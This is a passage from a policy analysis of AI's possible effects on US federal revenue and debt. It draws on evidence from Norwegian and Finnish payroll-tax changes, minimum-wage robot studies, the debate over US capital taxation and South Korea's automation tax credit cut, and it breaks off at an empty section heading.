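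The bigger problem is that ITIF's test measures revenue in dollars, not as a share of GDP. In the tenth year of its example, revenue is still about $4.7 trillion, but the economy is about 55 percent larger, so revenue has dropped from 17 percent of GDP to 11 percent. CBO expects federal spending to reach 24.4 percent of GDP in 2036. A government with that gap would be in serious fiscal trouble long before ITIF's test showed any erosion of the tax base.

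The same distinction holds in a much more dramatic forecast by Korinek, Jones and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent, and GDP growth rises to 15 percent a year. Revenue still doesn't fall under ITIF's test. For that to happen, the labor share would have to drop about 16 points in four years even at ordinary growth rates, and growth in this scenario is much faster. But at a 17 percent tax rate, a 15-point drop in the labor share reduces revenue by about 2.5 percent of GDP, before counting any extra tax on capital income. The government would collect more dollars than before but struggle to pay for anything whose cost rises with the economy.

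In Iselin and Nunn's scenario of rapid AI growth, in which income shifts from labor to capital, federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion (3.3 percent) higher than CBO's forecast, according to the summary in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income.

Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* points out that CBO expects a $2.2 trillion deficit in 2030, ten times the extra revenue. In the Yale scenario of slow AI growth, revenue hardly changes.

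The response is weak because the top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent, well below the top rate on salaries, and because the law shelters much capital from tax in retirement accounts and charitable endowments. Iselin told Axios that unless the taxation of capital income changes substantially, the government will be "leaving a lot of revenue on the table". Rising inequality among employees would push revenue up, since the best-paid face the highest rates.

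### Why faster growth reduces the debt

Dynan and colleagues estimate a much larger gain, most of it from the spending side. They start from CBO's long-term forecast, in which federal debt held by the public rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. This measure excludes money the government owes to its own trust funds, so it is smaller than the $40 trillion total. They then suppose that AI raises total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that does not come from adding workers or equipment, by more than CBO assumes.

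| Scenario | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Reduction in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Change in debt after 30 years, points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income | −39 |
| 2 | 0.5 | None | The top fifth of the income distribution | −49 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2% | The top fifth | −49 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | −49 |

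In the first scenario, GDP is about 5 percent higher than forecast after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty. Debt still rises, but to about 136 percent of GDP instead of 175. Of the 39-point improvement, 30 points come from lower spending and 2 from higher revenue, both measured as shares of GDP. The other 7 points come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest rates.

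Spending lags behind growth because of how Congress wrote the law and how CBO makes its projections. Social Security pensions for new retirees rise with wages, but after people retire, their pensions rise only with prices. Faster growth also lifts some families above the income limits for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. CBO assumes that extra growth would not raise spending on Medicare, the health program for older people, during the first ten years.

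Congress sets discretionary spending every year, including spending on defense, research and transport. Dynan and colleagues assume it rises with inflation for ten years and then, after a transition, with GDP. Under faster growth, its share of GDP would fall from 6.1 percent in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. Under CBO's method, it would fall to 4.0 percent.

Most of the debt relief in the American forecast comes from assuming something close to a partial freeze of public services, in the terms of the European model by Bastani and colleagues.

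Dynan and colleagues doubt that the freeze would last and warn that the improvement may be partly illusory. Revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and spending on benefit programs other than Social Security and the main health programs have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades. Defense spending has shown none for three. As the country grew richer, Congress generally spent more and kept taxes from rising as a share of income. If it does so again, much of the 39-point improvement would disappear.

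The fourth scenario is the most relevant to the government's dependence on taxing wages. Productivity growth is one percentage point higher than forecast, and after 30 years GDP is 35 percent larger than forecast. But all the additional income goes to owners of capital, and people who keep their jobs earn no more than they would have without AI. If the labor share starts at 60 percent, it would fall to about 44 percent. That is close to the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, but the fall takes three decades instead of four years.

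Dynan and colleagues estimate the tax rate on the new capital income by dividing it into two halves. One half comes from new investment that just covers its cost. They apply a 10 percent rate to this half because CBO puts the rate at about 6 percent for new equipment, whose cost firms can deduct quickly, and about 21 percent for buildings. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits. The company pays 21 percent on this income and the shareholder pays an effective 9 percent on what remains, for a combined rate of 28 percent (1 − 0.79 × 0.91). The two halves average 19 percent, and an allowance for tax evasion lowers that to 15 percent. By comparison, households in the top fifth pay an average federal rate of 25.9 percent on all their income.

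At a 15 percent tax rate, the government collects so little from the extra growth that debt falls by 49 points, no more than in the second scenario, where growth accelerates only half as much. If the same income went to both labor and capital within the top fifth, the government would collect 25.9 percent of it and debt would fall by 94 points, to about 81 percent of GDP, lower than today. The difference in tax rates between labor and capital therefore adds 45 points of GDP to the debt over 30 years.

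Greater inequality alone improves the budget because the top fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. This is why the second scenario is 10 points better than the first. The third scenario adds about 3 million displaced workers at any given time, more than the 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs that competition from China eliminated between 2000 and 2007. The debt figure doesn't change, but only because Dynan and colleagues leave out the extra benefits that displaced people would claim and assume that the remaining workers make up the lost work.

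### The cost of helping displaced workers

Other researchers do count those benefits. In May 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale used a survey of economists and AI experts, whose median forecast was that productivity would grow 2.5 percent a year between 2025 and 2030. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller 2026) reports that AI could cut the deficit by 1.63 percent of GDP by 2035. That figure fell to 0.78 percent after the Budget Lab allowed for people leaving the workforce and for some spending on displaced workers.

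Debt levels off as a share of the economy only in the most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The Budget Lab tried two levels of support, one matching the $5,500 the government now spends per unemployed worker and the other matching the $42,400 it spends per retiree. Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, reports that neither would keep the debt at its current level. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab, told Angelo that AI was unlikely to be a source of free, unlimited money.

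Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation productivity surge could cut annual deficits from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent within ten years. But effects particular to an AI boom could together offset more than half of that reduction. If AI improves medicine, people would live longer and draw pensions for longer. An AI arms race could raise defense spending. Some people would stop working and claim income support, interest rates would rise, and income would shift from labor to capital.

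Support could also cost far more than the Budget Lab's higher figure implies if it went to everyone. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal basic income paying every person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. Extending unemployment insurance or reviving wage insurance would cost much less. Unemployment insurance now replaces about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks in most cases. Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when their new job pays less than the old one.

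A smaller AI boom would improve the budget less. Gaudette and Moller, of the think tank Third Way, combined a cautious productivity forecast from the University of Pennsylvania with CBO's rules for how growth affects the budget. They estimated that AI would lower federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035, less than a quarter of the 2026 deficit.

### Growing out of debt

American officials still treat growth as the way to deal with the debt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a G20 meeting that the world was awash in debt and could only grow its way out, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?*. He has said of the American debt that "with 3% growth, we grow our way out of this", a claim that Steil and Schuster (2026) examine in *Can We “Grow Our Way” Out of Debt?*.

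The ratio of debt to GDP stays constant when the debt and the economy grow at the same rate. With debt at 101 percent of GDP and a deficit of 6.2 percent, the economy would have to grow by about 6.5 percent a year, including inflation, to hold the ratio steady. Real growth of 3 percent plus inflation of 2 percent gives only about 5 percent. But faster growth also narrows the deficit, mostly because spending lags behind growth, and Steil and Schuster find that the ratio roughly stabilizes at 3 percent real growth. They note that the country has reached 3 percent in only five calendar years since 2000.

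The administration forecasts average growth of 3.0 percent a year, while CBO forecasts 1.8 percent, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. Much of this disagreement is about productivity. CBO expects AI to add only 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth between 2026 and 2036. That would make output 1 percent higher by 2036 than without AI, as Fortune (2026) reports. CBO expects wider use of generative AI to speed up productivity growth in later years of the forecast, while an aging population holds back the labor supply.

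The Trump administration expects much more from AI. It hopes that AI and other new technologies will help make up for a shrinking workforce, which its immigration restrictions have made smaller. It has also used the expected productivity boom to argue for lower interest rates, and Kevin Warsh, now chair of the Federal Reserve, adopted the argument, according to Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026). Lower rates would save the Treasury a great deal, since it spent $931 billion on net interest in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, more than the $804 billion it spent on defense, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026).

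CBO's models assume that faster productivity growth raises interest rates by roughly the same amount, because investors seek more funding when projects pay better. Dynan and colleagues calculate that if rates did not change in their first scenario, debt after 30 years would be lower by a further 12 percentage points of GDP. The administration's argument that AI can fix the debt therefore depends on growth being faster than CBO expects and on interest rates rising less in response than its models assume.

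Treasury Secretary Bessent has less room to use the alternatives. In June 2026 he ruled out both higher taxes and lower benefits for older people, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *10,000 Boomers a day, $39 trillion in debt, and no benefit cuts*. But CBO expects the reserves of Social Security's retirement fund, which depends mainly on payroll taxes, to run out in 2032. Bessent also wants to halve the deficit to 3 percent of GDP, though it rose from 5.8 percent in fiscal 2025 to 6.2 percent in 2026, according to Lawder (2026), in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*.

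The evidence that debt pushes the government toward faster AI is indirect. Officials link the debt to growth and, separately, growth to AI. They also have other reasons to promote the technology, including competition with China, and might well do so with a balanced budget. Many economists think AI will not produce enough growth to fix the debt. Justin Wolfers argues in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026) that even optimists do not forecast enough. Even if they are right, a finance minister who has ruled out tax rises and benefit cuts has a reason to welcome any technology that might deliver growth.

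Losing labor taxes would weaken this incentive without removing it. In the fourth scenario of Dynan and colleagues, 6 percent fewer people work and all the new income goes to capital, yet debt as a share of GDP is still 49 points lower than in CBO's forecast. A government that cared only about that ratio would choose rapid automation over none. The ratio would be lower still if the government could tax the new income as heavily as it taxes high earners today. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* favors strengthening taxes on capital income over creating a new tax on AI. ITIF objects that higher capital taxes would discourage investment and slow the adoption of AI, and Dynan and colleagues agree that they would reduce investment and growth to some extent. A government counting on AI to contain its debt would therefore be reluctant to raise capital taxes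 during the boom.

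## Norway's payroll tax reform

Labor taxes may also lead firms to automate without any government decision about automation, but this is hard to test. Governments usually raise payroll taxes for every employer at once, which leaves no unaffected firms for comparison, or raise them during downturns, which also affect hiring. Norway was an exception. In 2004 it raised the tax for only some employers, for legal reasons unrelated to local business conditions, and in 2007 it unexpectedly lowered it again.

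### A tax based on where employees lived

Since the 1970s, a Norwegian employer's payroll tax rate had depended on where each employee lived. Employers paid 14.1 percent of the wage for someone in one of the largest cities and less for people in remote regions, down to nothing in the far north. The government set the lower rates to keep people and jobs in those regions. Employees everywhere paid 7.8 percent and had the same right to benefits, whatever rate their employer paid.

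Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market, under the supervision of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). In 1999 EFTA's court ruled that the regional rates broke the market's rules. The government responded in 2003 by planning to raise the low rates to 14.1 percent by 2007, except in the far north. It began raising them in 2004 and expected the change to be permanent. But in July 2006 EFTA's supervisors accepted the old system under new guidelines on regional aid, and the low rates returned in January 2007.

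Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner (2026), in *Taxing Labor*, use this episode to study 11,868 private firms. For each firm, they calculated how much the government's plan would raise the average tax rate on its 2003 workforce by 2007. They used the 2003 workforce because a firm could later lower its tax by hiring people who lived elsewhere. The 2,016 firms they call treated faced a rise of at least 3 percentage points, and 6.1 points on average. The other 9,852 faced an average rise of 0.3 points. Two firms in the same town could be in different groups if their staff commuted from different places.

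They then compared how the two groups changed after 2004. This comparison is fair only if the groups would have developed in parallel without the reform, as they had from 1999 to 2003. The study leaves out the smallest firms because the government gave every firm a subsidy of up to 270,000 kroner (about $38,000) a year, which covered most of the smallest firms' extra tax.

### What the firms did

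Pay at the treated firms hardly changed relative to the others, whereas it would have fallen by almost 6 percent if workers had borne the tax. Employing people therefore became more expensive, and employment at the treated firms fell by 6 percent. That is about 1 percent fewer jobs for each 1 percent rise in labor costs, compared with an average of 0.55 percent in earlier studies. The firms hired less and opened fewer new plants, but people who already worked there in 2003 were no more likely to lose their jobs.

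The share of treated firms that imported automation equipment, such as robots, automatic machine tools and conveyors, also rose by 2.1 percentage points from 23 percent. Fewer firms did research and development (R&D), but those that did spent so much more that the total rose by about 21 percent. Norway's R&D tax credit, introduced in 2002, may have amplified the increase. In surveys, treated firms more often reported new production processes and innovations that cut labor costs, though these estimates are imprecise. They reported no more new products than other firms.

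Sales held steady with fewer workers, so value added per worker rose by 6.2 percent. Total factor productivity, which also accounts for the extra equipment, rose by only 0.4 percent. Labor's share of the firms' value added fell by about 5 percent.

The labor share, counting payroll tax, is the cost of a worker divided by the value added per worker, so it doesn't change if both rise by 6 percent. The 5 percent fall in the share is an average for 2004 to 2010, and much of it probably comes from the years after 2006, when the firms paid the old tax rate again but still produced more per worker.

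The employment gap between the two groups also showed no sign of closing by 2010, four years after the tax had returned to its old level. Ku and colleagues conclude that the firms had changed how they produced. With unchanged technology, a 1 percent rise in labor costs should change the labor share by 1 − *δ* percent, where *δ* measures how readily firms substitute machines for people (the elasticity of substitution). Most estimates of *δ* are below 1, so the share should have risen with the tax and returned to normal afterwards, but it fell and stayed down. In their model, firms also decide which tasks to give to machines, and higher labor costs lead them to give machines more tasks.

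Automation cannot account for all the lost employment, because only firms with a wage bill above 5.3 million kroner (about $750,000) imported more automation equipment and raised R&D spending. Smaller firms also cut jobs, but they reduced R&D and showed little sign of adopting new technology.

The higher tax also raised less money than it would have if firms had kept hiring. Suppose a treated firm has a wage bill of 100 and pays 7.9 percent, the average rate for such firms in 2003. A rise of 6.1 points would increase its tax from 7.9 to 14.0, but with 6 percent fewer employees it would pay 13.2. If the old rate returned while its workforce was still smaller, it would pay 7.4, less than at the start. The country loses this revenue only if the people the firm did not hire failed to find similar work elsewhere, which Ku and colleagues could not observe.

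### Finland, where firms bought fewer machines

Finnish firms facing a similar tax reacted differently. Until 2010, an employer in Finland paid a higher payroll tax rate if its capital depreciation, the yearly loss in value of its equipment and buildings, passed €50,500 and equaled at least 10 percent of its labor costs. Lawmakers introduced the rule in 1973 to help firms that relied on labor. Meeting both conditions raised the rate on the employer's whole payroll by 2.6 percentage points on average.

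Benzarti and Harju (2020), in *Using Payroll Tax Variation to Unpack the Black Box of Firm-Level Production*, compare firms just below the threshold with firms just above it, leaving out those that bunched near it to avoid the tax. As a check, they repeat the comparison for the years after 2010, when the rule no longer existed, and most of the differences disappear.

| | Norway, tax up about 6 points | Finland, tax up about 2.6 points |
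|---|---|---|
| Pay per worker | No clear change | No clear change |
| Employment | −6% | −8.9% |
| Investment | +7%, but too imprecise to tell from zero | −13.9% (machinery −18%) |
| R&D spending | +21% | +24%, at the few firms that do any |
| Sales | No clear change | −6.5%, not clearly different from the check years |
| Labor productivity | +6.2% (per worker) | +12.8% (per euro of labor costs) |

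The Finnish firms cut both workers and machines. If firms always had the money to invest, this would mean that machines and workers are complements, so that a firm with fewer workers needs fewer machines. Benzarti and Harju think it more likely that the tax left the firms with less cash to invest. The job losses fell almost entirely on people with less education and on routine and manual workers, whose employment dropped by 20.7 percent.

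The Finnish rule may also have discouraged investment directly, since a firm just above the threshold could return to the lower rate by letting its equipment age. The employment effect is suspiciously large, at roughly 3 to 4 percent fewer jobs for each 1 percent rise in labor costs, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

VATT, Finland's state-run economic research institute, reports in *Higher payroll tax rates lead to substantial employment responses* (2021) that a higher payroll tax also reduced what the government could collect from other taxes, because the firms invested less and earned smaller profits.

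In both Norway and Finland, employers bore the tax and responded by employing fewer people, but their use of machines differed. One possible explanation is that firms with spare cash and enough scale automate when labor becomes more expensive, while smaller or poorer firms simply shrink. The smaller Norwegian firms behaved much like the Finnish firms.

### Minimum wages and robots

American evidence comes from minimum wages, which raise the cost of low-paid workers without a tax. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) linked data on which factories imported industrial robots to census records for 1992 to 2021. Their preferred method compares similar firms on either side of a state border, where the local economy is much the same but the minimum wage differs. A 10 percent higher minimum wage is associated with about 8 percent more robot adoption,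 relative to the average. For example, if 5 in 100 factories would otherwise have adopted robots, 5.4 would do so.

Fortune describes similar findings from China for 2008 to 2012, and from Germany, where plants with many routine manual workers were the most likely to buy robots after the country introduced a minimum wage in 2015. The American study does not follow the workers, so it does not show whether workers replaced by robots found other jobs.

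An employer can, at least in principle, offset a payroll tax by paying workers less, but it cannot offset a minimum wage this way for its lowest-paid workers. The robot studies therefore measure what firms do once labor has become more expensive. The Norwegian and Finnish results are better evidence on whether a labor tax makes it more expensive.

### Does the American tax code favor machines?

These studies measure small differences between firms, while Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, try to estimate the effect of a whole tax system. They argue that the United States taxes labor so much more heavily than equipment that firms automate tasks people could do almost as cheaply.

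They start by calculating effective tax rates. The rate on capital is the share of a machine's pre-tax return that goes to taxes. If a machine returns 5 percent and the investor keeps 4.5 percent after all taxes, the rate is 10 percent. For labor, they add the 15.3 percent payroll tax, an average income tax of about 10 percent, and an allowance for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at about 65 cents per dollar the employer spends.

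The estimated tax rate on labor is 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the public benefits people lose when they work. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. More generous deductions for equipment explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

Expensing is the most generous of these deductions. For example, a machine costs 100 and brings in 110 a year later, a return of 10 percent, and the corporate tax rate is 21 percent. If the firm can deduct the cost only at the end of that year, it pays tax on a profit of 10 and keeps 107.9, a return of 7.9 percent. Under expensing, it deducts the 100 at once, which saves 21 in tax, so the machine costs it 79. A year later it pays 21 percent of the 110 in tax and keeps 86.9. That is a 10 percent return on 79, the same as without any tax.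 If the firm also borrows and deducts the interest, the effective tax rate can fall below zero.

In one model, a firm automates a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a person, taxes included. The last task it automates saves it almost nothing. Returning that task to a person would therefore cost the economy little and create a job, which is valuable if heavy taxes and other frictions already keep employment too low. Acemoglu and colleagues, who developed the model, call this "so-so" automation.

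They then work out the tax rates that would raise the necessary revenue with the least harm to welfare. For capital and labor respectively, the formulas are

*τ*ₖ/(1 − *τ*ₖ) = *M*/*ε*ₖ and *τ*ₗ/(1 − *τ*ₗ) = *M*/*ε*ₗ − *W*

where *τ* is the tax rate and *ε* is how many percent more capital or labor people supply when their after-tax return rises by 1 percent. *M* reflects how badly the government needs revenue, and *W* is a correction for the frictions that hold down employment. Their baseline has *ε*ₖ = 0.65 and *ε*ₗ = 0.7, and their results imply an *M* of about 0.236 and a *W* of about 0.115. The best rates are then 26.7 percent on capital and 18.2 percent on labor, nearly the reverse of the actual system.

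Moving from the rates of the 2010s to these would raise employment by 4.0 percent and the labor share by 0.8 percentage points. The welfare gain would be small, at 0.38 percent of consumption. The table shows estimates for several reforms that would each cost the government as much as the capital tax cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s.

| Reform, starting from the year 2000 | Tax on labor, % | Tax on equipment and software, % | Change in employment | Cost per extra job |
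|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cuts in capital taxes | 25.5 | 10.0 | +1.0% | $162,851 |
| Cut in labor taxes instead | 21.1 | 20.0 | +3.6% | $45,954 |
| Best combination | 18.2 | 26.7 | +5.1% | $32,378 |

The actual cuts created few jobs for the money, partly because they encouraged automation. A cut in labor taxes would have discouraged it, which is also one argument for funding social insurance with something other than payroll taxes. Where governments cannot set the best tax rates, Acemoglu and colleagues favor an extra tax on automating tasks that people still do well.

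### The argument over capital taxes

Critics have mainly attacked the 5 percent figure. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that expensing gives machines the same treatment wages have always had, since a firm deducts a salary in full in the year it pays it. Watson makes the same point in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* and cites work by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who found that taxes on labor were only slightly higher than taxes on capital in 2018. According to Michel, average tax rates on investment mostly fall between about 25 and 35 percent, while the average federal rate on labor is 17 percent.

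Much of this disagreement is about which tax rate matters. The firm in the example above pays no tax on a machine that only just covers its cost, but it pays 21 percent on any profit beyond that. Its average rate on all investment can therefore be high while its rate on a barely worthwhile machine is close to zero. Watson makes the same point and thinks a tax system should work this way. The decision to automate one more task depends on the rate for the barely worthwhile machine, so the critics' figures don't refute Acemoglu and colleagues on this point.

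The economist Eric Zwick, in a comment printed with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, raises a more technical objection, that their estimate of the corporate tax rate may be too low. They base it on the revenue the government collected, which generous deductions reduce for a few years and increase later, once the firm has used up its deductions. Michel thinks this timing error largely explains the 5 percent. But the error should matter less under full expensing. In the paper's formulas, full expensing cancels the corporate rate for a machine bought with shareholders' money. For one bought with borrowed money, a higher corporate rate makes the effective rate even lower.

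Zwick also doubts that expensing matters much for automation, because it changes when a firm deducts a machine's cost but not how much it deducts. If a firm would otherwise deduct a $100 machine in ten equal yearly parts, starting at once, expensing is worth about $3.30 with a 21 percent tax and 4 percent interest, and about 90 cents with 1 percent interest. Both amounts are small next to the 6 percent rise in labor costs that Norwegian firms faced. Studies that Zwick cites found that faster deductions raised investment and left employment unchanged or higher, though in one, firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones.

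Others questioned the assumption about how people supply capital. Robert Hall, an economist who discussed the paper, thought that an *ε*ₖ of 0.65 was far too low, because most capital belongs to wealthy people who respond strongly to its return. He suggested a best rate of around 10 percent, which is roughly what the formula gives if *ε*ₖ is 2 and *M* stays the same. Daron Acemoglu replied that the best recent studies put *ε*ₖ near 0.7, but agreed that it was uncertain. Olivier Blanchard, another participant, was disappointed to see so little direct evidence that taxes change how much firms automate. The Norwegian study now provides some of that evidence for one country.

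The evidence from Norway also weakens one of the critics' arguments. Michel accepts that the employer's payroll tax is the one significant difference left between hiring a person and buying a machine, but says that workers pay it through lower wages, so it gives firms no reason to prefer machines. However, wages did not fall in Norway or Finland, and Norwegian wages still hadn't adjusted to the higher tax after three years. Wages might fall over several decades, and a tax on all employers in a country could lower them more than a tax on only some.

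### The 2025 tax law

The 2017 law allowed full expensing for equipment from 2018 to 2022, after which the deduction was due to shrink. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 made full expensing permanent for qualifying property acquired after January 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Notice* (2026). The act also added a temporary 100 percent deduction for buildings used in production, as Potomac Law's *What Businesses Should Know About the New 100 Percent Bonus Depreciation Rules* explains. Research spending also qualifies for an immediate deduction, Michel notes, but firms must still spread the cost of most other buildings over three to four decades.

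Congress has therefore made the low rate on equipment that Acemoglu and colleagues estimated for 2018 a lasting part of the tax code. It did so while the deficit was large and most federal revenue came from wages. The law did not narrow the gap between taxes on work and taxes on machines. Zwick's point about interest rates has the opposite implication when rates are higher than in the 2010s, because an early deduction is then worth more.

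### From factory machines to AI subscriptions

This evidence all concerns equipment, mostly in factories. Firms typically pay for AI by the month or by use, which changes several things.

In Norway only the larger firms automated, probably because machines and the research to use them are expensive upfront, and in Finland a shortage of cash seems to have held firms back. AI services have a low upfront cost, so even a firm with ten employees can subscribe to one. Labor taxes could therefore affect the technology choices of many small firms that would never have bought a robot. A subscription is also easy to cancel, so a temporary tax rise might have a less lasting effect than it did in Norway, although a firm that has reorganized its work around software may not go back to hiring.

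Expensing does little for firms that subscribe to an AI service, because they already deduct the fee as an ordinary cost. It helps the company that buys the processors, and subscribers benefit only if competition lowers prices. Cutting a tax break for machines, as South Korea did with its automation tax credit, would likewise affect AI users mainly through the price of the service. The tax on employees' pay applies whichever kind of automation a firm is considering.

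In Finland the tax reduced employment among routine and manual workers and left graduate employment unchanged, whereas AI competes more with analysts, lawyers and programmers. In the United States the full 15.3 percent payroll tax applies only to earnings below a yearly cap, which roughly 95 percent of earners stay under. It therefore adds proportionally less to the cost of employing the best-paid workers, who pay a larger share of their earnings in income tax. Nobody has yet shown that employers of such workers respond to labor taxes as the Nordic firms did.

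The price of AI probably matters more than payroll taxes. A tax changes a firm's decision only when a person and the software cost about the same. If software does a $200,000 job for $5,000, the firm will switch whatever the payroll tax is. If the software is still slightly too expensive but its price halves every year, a 6 percent rise in labor costs like Norway's makes it cheaper than a worker about one month sooner. The whole average tax wedge in rich countries, 35.1 percent of labor costs, would make it cheaper seven to eight months sooner, and only if employers bore all of it.

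## South Korea's cut in its automation tax credit

In 2018, South Korea cut a tax credit for companies that bought automation equipment. Newspapers called this the world's first robot tax, a term for any tax, or loss of a tax break, that makes automation equipment more expensive. The government's motives had little to do with robots, but the cut has become the main real-world test of what a robot tax might do.

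### What the credit paid

A tax credit lets a firm subtract part of its spending directly from its tax bill. South Korea introduced its automation tax credit in 2002 to help firms afford expensive equipment and compete abroad, according to Braun's dissertation, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026). The credit covered industrial robots as well as design software, automatic warehouses and machines for making computer chips. The dissertation's first chapter, written with four co-authors, evaluates the cut in the credit.

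Through 2017, South Korea's automation tax credit covered 7 percent of the purchase price for small firms, 5 percent for medium-sized firms and 3 percent for large firms. In 2018 the rate fell to 3 percent for medium-sized firms and 1 percent for large firms, and stayed at 7 percent for small firms. ITIF reports that the rate for large firms fell from 7 to 3 percent, but no firm's rate fell by more than two percentage points.

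A medium-sized firm that bought $100,000 of equipment therefore lost $2,000 in tax credits. Robots made in Korea cost about $22,000 on average, so the cut added roughly $440, or 2 percent, to the cost of one. By comparison, the Norwegian reform raised the cost of workers by about 6 percent.

The credit still mattered to the firms that used it. Braun cites Kang and colleagues, who analyzed tax returns and found that manufacturers claimed more through this credit than through all other investment credits combined. Almost a quarter of large firms used it, compared with about 5 percent of small ones, and it reduced users' tax bills by 5 to 15 percent.

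### Why the government cut it

In August 2017, three months after President Moon Jae-in took office, South Korea's finance ministry announced a tax reform. The automation credit was due to expire at the end of that year, and the ministry proposed extending it to the end of 2019 at lower rates (Yoon, 2017, *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*). An unnamed industry source told Yoon that the change did not tax robots directly but amounted to a similar policy.

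The Telegraph, a British newspaper, described the tax credit cut as the first tax on robots and linked it to fears of mass unemployment, according to Robohub's *South Korea introduces world's first robot tax*. *Robotization and Labor Market Dynamics in South Korea*, a 2021 conference paper, later repeated the claim that the government wanted to slow the growth of automation, citing a press article.

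The official proposals do not support the view that the cut was meant to hold back robots. KPMG's *Korean Tax Update* (2017), which goes through the ministry's bill item by item, gives no separate reason for the cut. It lists the automation credit together with the credit for safety equipment, which fell to the same rates. Holding back robots would have given the government no reason to make safety equipment more expensive. The ministry also reduced the credits for environmental equipment and for large firms' research, and raised the top corporate tax rate to 25 percent.

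The whole reform's stated aims were to create jobs, redistribute income and broaden the revenue base, according to *2017년 세법개정안, 복지 확대와 공평과세를 위한 첫 걸음* (2017), a statement by PSPD, a civic group that wanted higher welfare spending. PSPD complained that the bill would raise only 5.5 trillion won a year (about $4.9 billion). The Korea Times (2017) reported that parliament passed the reform in December and that about 70 conglomerates faced an extra 2 trillion won in tax from 2018, which the government planned to spend on social programs.

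Creating jobs was one of the ministry's aims, but it pursued this mainly through a new credit for hiring. Under the bill, a medium-sized firm would receive 5 million won a year for up to two years for each additional regular worker, whether or not it invested. A firm that spent 1 billion won on machines would lose 20 million won of automation credit, but could gain the same amount by employing two more regular workers for two years. The reform did shift the balance from machines toward workers, but most of the evidence suggests that the ministry cut the automation credit, which was due to expire, to raise revenue and make the system fairer between large and small firms.

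A Korean tax lecture published by CFE (2022) reaches the same conclusion. It calls the robot tax story a misunderstanding and describes the cut as part of a general overhaul of tax breaks. ETNews reported that in February 2019 the same government extended the credit to AI hardware and industrial 3D printers, so it probably did not want less automation.

Korea's tax mix helps explain why the ministry turned to large companies. According to PSPD's *2017년 세법개정 방안* (2017), corporate tax raised 14.9 percent of Korean tax revenue in 2012, compared with an OECD average of 8.5 percent, while personal income tax raised 15.0 percent, compared with 24.5 percent. Equipment credits reduced corporate tax, on which Korea relied unusually heavily. The government therefore made automation more expensive to meet budget needs, although there was no sign that machines were eroding its labor taxes.

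### What happened to robot purchases

*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is the first version of the study that became the dissertation chapter. It uses counts of newly installed robots by industry from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, and company accounts for 2014 to 2021.

Among Korean industries, each additional percentage point in the share of affected firms was associated with 33 fewer new robots a year, about 4 percent of what an average industry installed before the reform.

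They also compared Korea with Japan, which has a similar income level and many robots. After the reform, Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots a year than the Japanese trend implied. Braun reports 28 percent in the introduction, the figure ITIF repeats, and 30.2 percent in the results. The standard error implies a range from about 3 to 50 percent, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

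A 30 percent fall is a very large response to a 2 percent rise in price. Braun considers it broadly consistent with earlier research, including a study by Eichfelder and colleagues in which investment fell by 17 to 20 percent after a government withdrew an accelerated deduction. Braun calculates that such a deduction is worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 machine, close to the $2,000 that Korean firms lost.

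Even so, part of the fall in Korean installations probably had other causes. Installations began to decline in 2017, even though firms had a reason to buy before the credit rates dropped. A higher corporate tax also took effect in 2018. Lee reports in *If Corporate Tax Burden Decreases by 1%P, Facility Investment Increases by 6.3%* that a business institute blamed the tax increase for two years of falling equipment investment.

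In April 2018, Japan began withdrawing research and other productivity-related tax credits from large firms whose income was growing but that barely raised pay or investment, according to a Japanese tax guide from Profession Net. Firms that raised both enough received larger credits. Japan was pressing companies to invest while Korea was reducing its support, so the gap between the two countries reflects both policies. The comparison within Korea avoids this problem, but it can't fully separate the effect of the automation credit from the effects of other measures that targeted larger firms.

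### Did firms hire more people?

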